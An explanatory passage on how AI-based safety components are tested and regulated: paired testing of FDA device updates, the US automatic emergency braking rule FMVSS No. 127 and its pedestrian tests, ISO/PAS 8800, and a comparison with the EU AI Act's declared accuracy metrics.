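Testing both versions of a device on the same cases usually takes far fewer cases than testing them on separate ones, because only the cases on which the versions disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 6% of positives, about 190 positives are enough for a five-point margin. But a company that reuses one test set for update after update may gradually tune the device to it.

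Like the tolerance of a statistical alarm, the margin should be based on the harm that the extra misses would cause.

Losses can also add up over several updates. A version whose sensitivity is truly two percentage points lower has about a 36% chance of passing the test with 565 positives. If five such updates passed, each compared with the version before it, sensitivity would fall from 0.90 to 0.80. Comparing every update with the version the FDA originally authorised, and setting a fixed minimum sensitivity, would prevent much of this decline.

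### Testing the whole car

Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 is the US rule on automatic emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted it in 2024 for new cars and other light vehicles. In the pedestrian tests, a tester drives the car towards a mannequin under set conditions, and the car has to brake by itself without touching the mannequin. The rule sets no minimum recall for the pedestrian detector.

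In the pedestrian tests, an adult crosses, stands in or walks along the road, or a child runs out from behind parked cars. The car's top speed is between 50 and 65 km/h, depending on the scenario. Some tests take place in the dark, lit mainly by the car's headlights. In other tests, a car travelling at up to 100 km/h must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, although the driver also brakes at the highest speeds.

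This test covers more than a detector metric can. A car fails if its detector misses the mannequin, its software takes too long to respond, or its brakes are too weak. A car whose detector has a recall of 0.99 would still fail if it always detected people half a second too late.

The tests provide much less evidence about how often the system fails in ordinary traffic. If a car had an independent 5% chance of hitting the mannequin in each run, it would have a 36% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. The mannequins are standardised, so a detector that, like SMIRK, is weak at detecting construction workers could pass every test. The tests are not run in rain or snow.

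The rule has two tests for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. It must not brake hard in either. These tests would not detect ghost braking for a shadow or a bridge, but NHTSA can still investigate such braking as a safety defect, as it did with Tesla in 2022.

The 2024 version of the rule requires most manufacturers to comply from 1 September 2029 and gives small ones another year. Carmakers objected that the no-contact requirement was too strict at the higher speeds. NHTSA rejected most of their requests for changes in November 2024, and an industry group challenged the rule in court in January 2025, so both the date and the test speeds remain open to dispute.

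Engineers still need requirements for the detector itself, since they can't wait for a finished car to find out whether it works. Under ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, developers derive the safety requirements for an AI component from those of the vehicle and support them with a structured argument and evidence. The metrics therefore have to relate to how the component could contribute to harm in the conditions where the vehicle will drive. There is no universal recall figure, so a developer who borrowed a target, as SMIRK's did, would still have to justify it for that vehicle.

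### Flexible declarations and fixed tests

| | AI Act | FDA change control plan | US braking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the metric | The provider | The manufacturer, with FDA review | NHTSA |
| Who sets the limit | The provider, within "appropriate" | The manufacturer, with FDA review | NHTSA: no contact |
| Conditions tested | Those the provider selects | Those in the authorised plan | A fixed list of scenarios |

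The AI Act's flexibility is justified because a single limit for every high-risk system would be far too strict for some and too lax for others, and legislators could not update it each time the technology improved. But without rules for measurement, two providers can declare the same recall after testing on very different populations, leaving buyers unable to tell which product is better.

A fixed outcome test makes comparison easy, and anyone with a track and the right equipment can repeat it. But manufacturers know the scenarios and can design for them. Adding scenarios would help, but each one makes testing more expensive, and rare conditions would still be missing.

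The FDA's approach partly avoids both problems, because the limit can suit the device and an outsider reviews it before the results are known. But the approach depends heavily on the reviewers, and much of a plan may remain confidential. Where the targets are public, as with IDx-DR, doctors can check the results against them.

The European accuracy standard could make declared metrics easier to check without setting one limit for everyone. It could require providers to choose the metric before testing and to report recall and the false positive rate at the threshold in use, with confidence intervals and a description of the test population. A provider could still pick an easy population, but the buyer could see this from the description.
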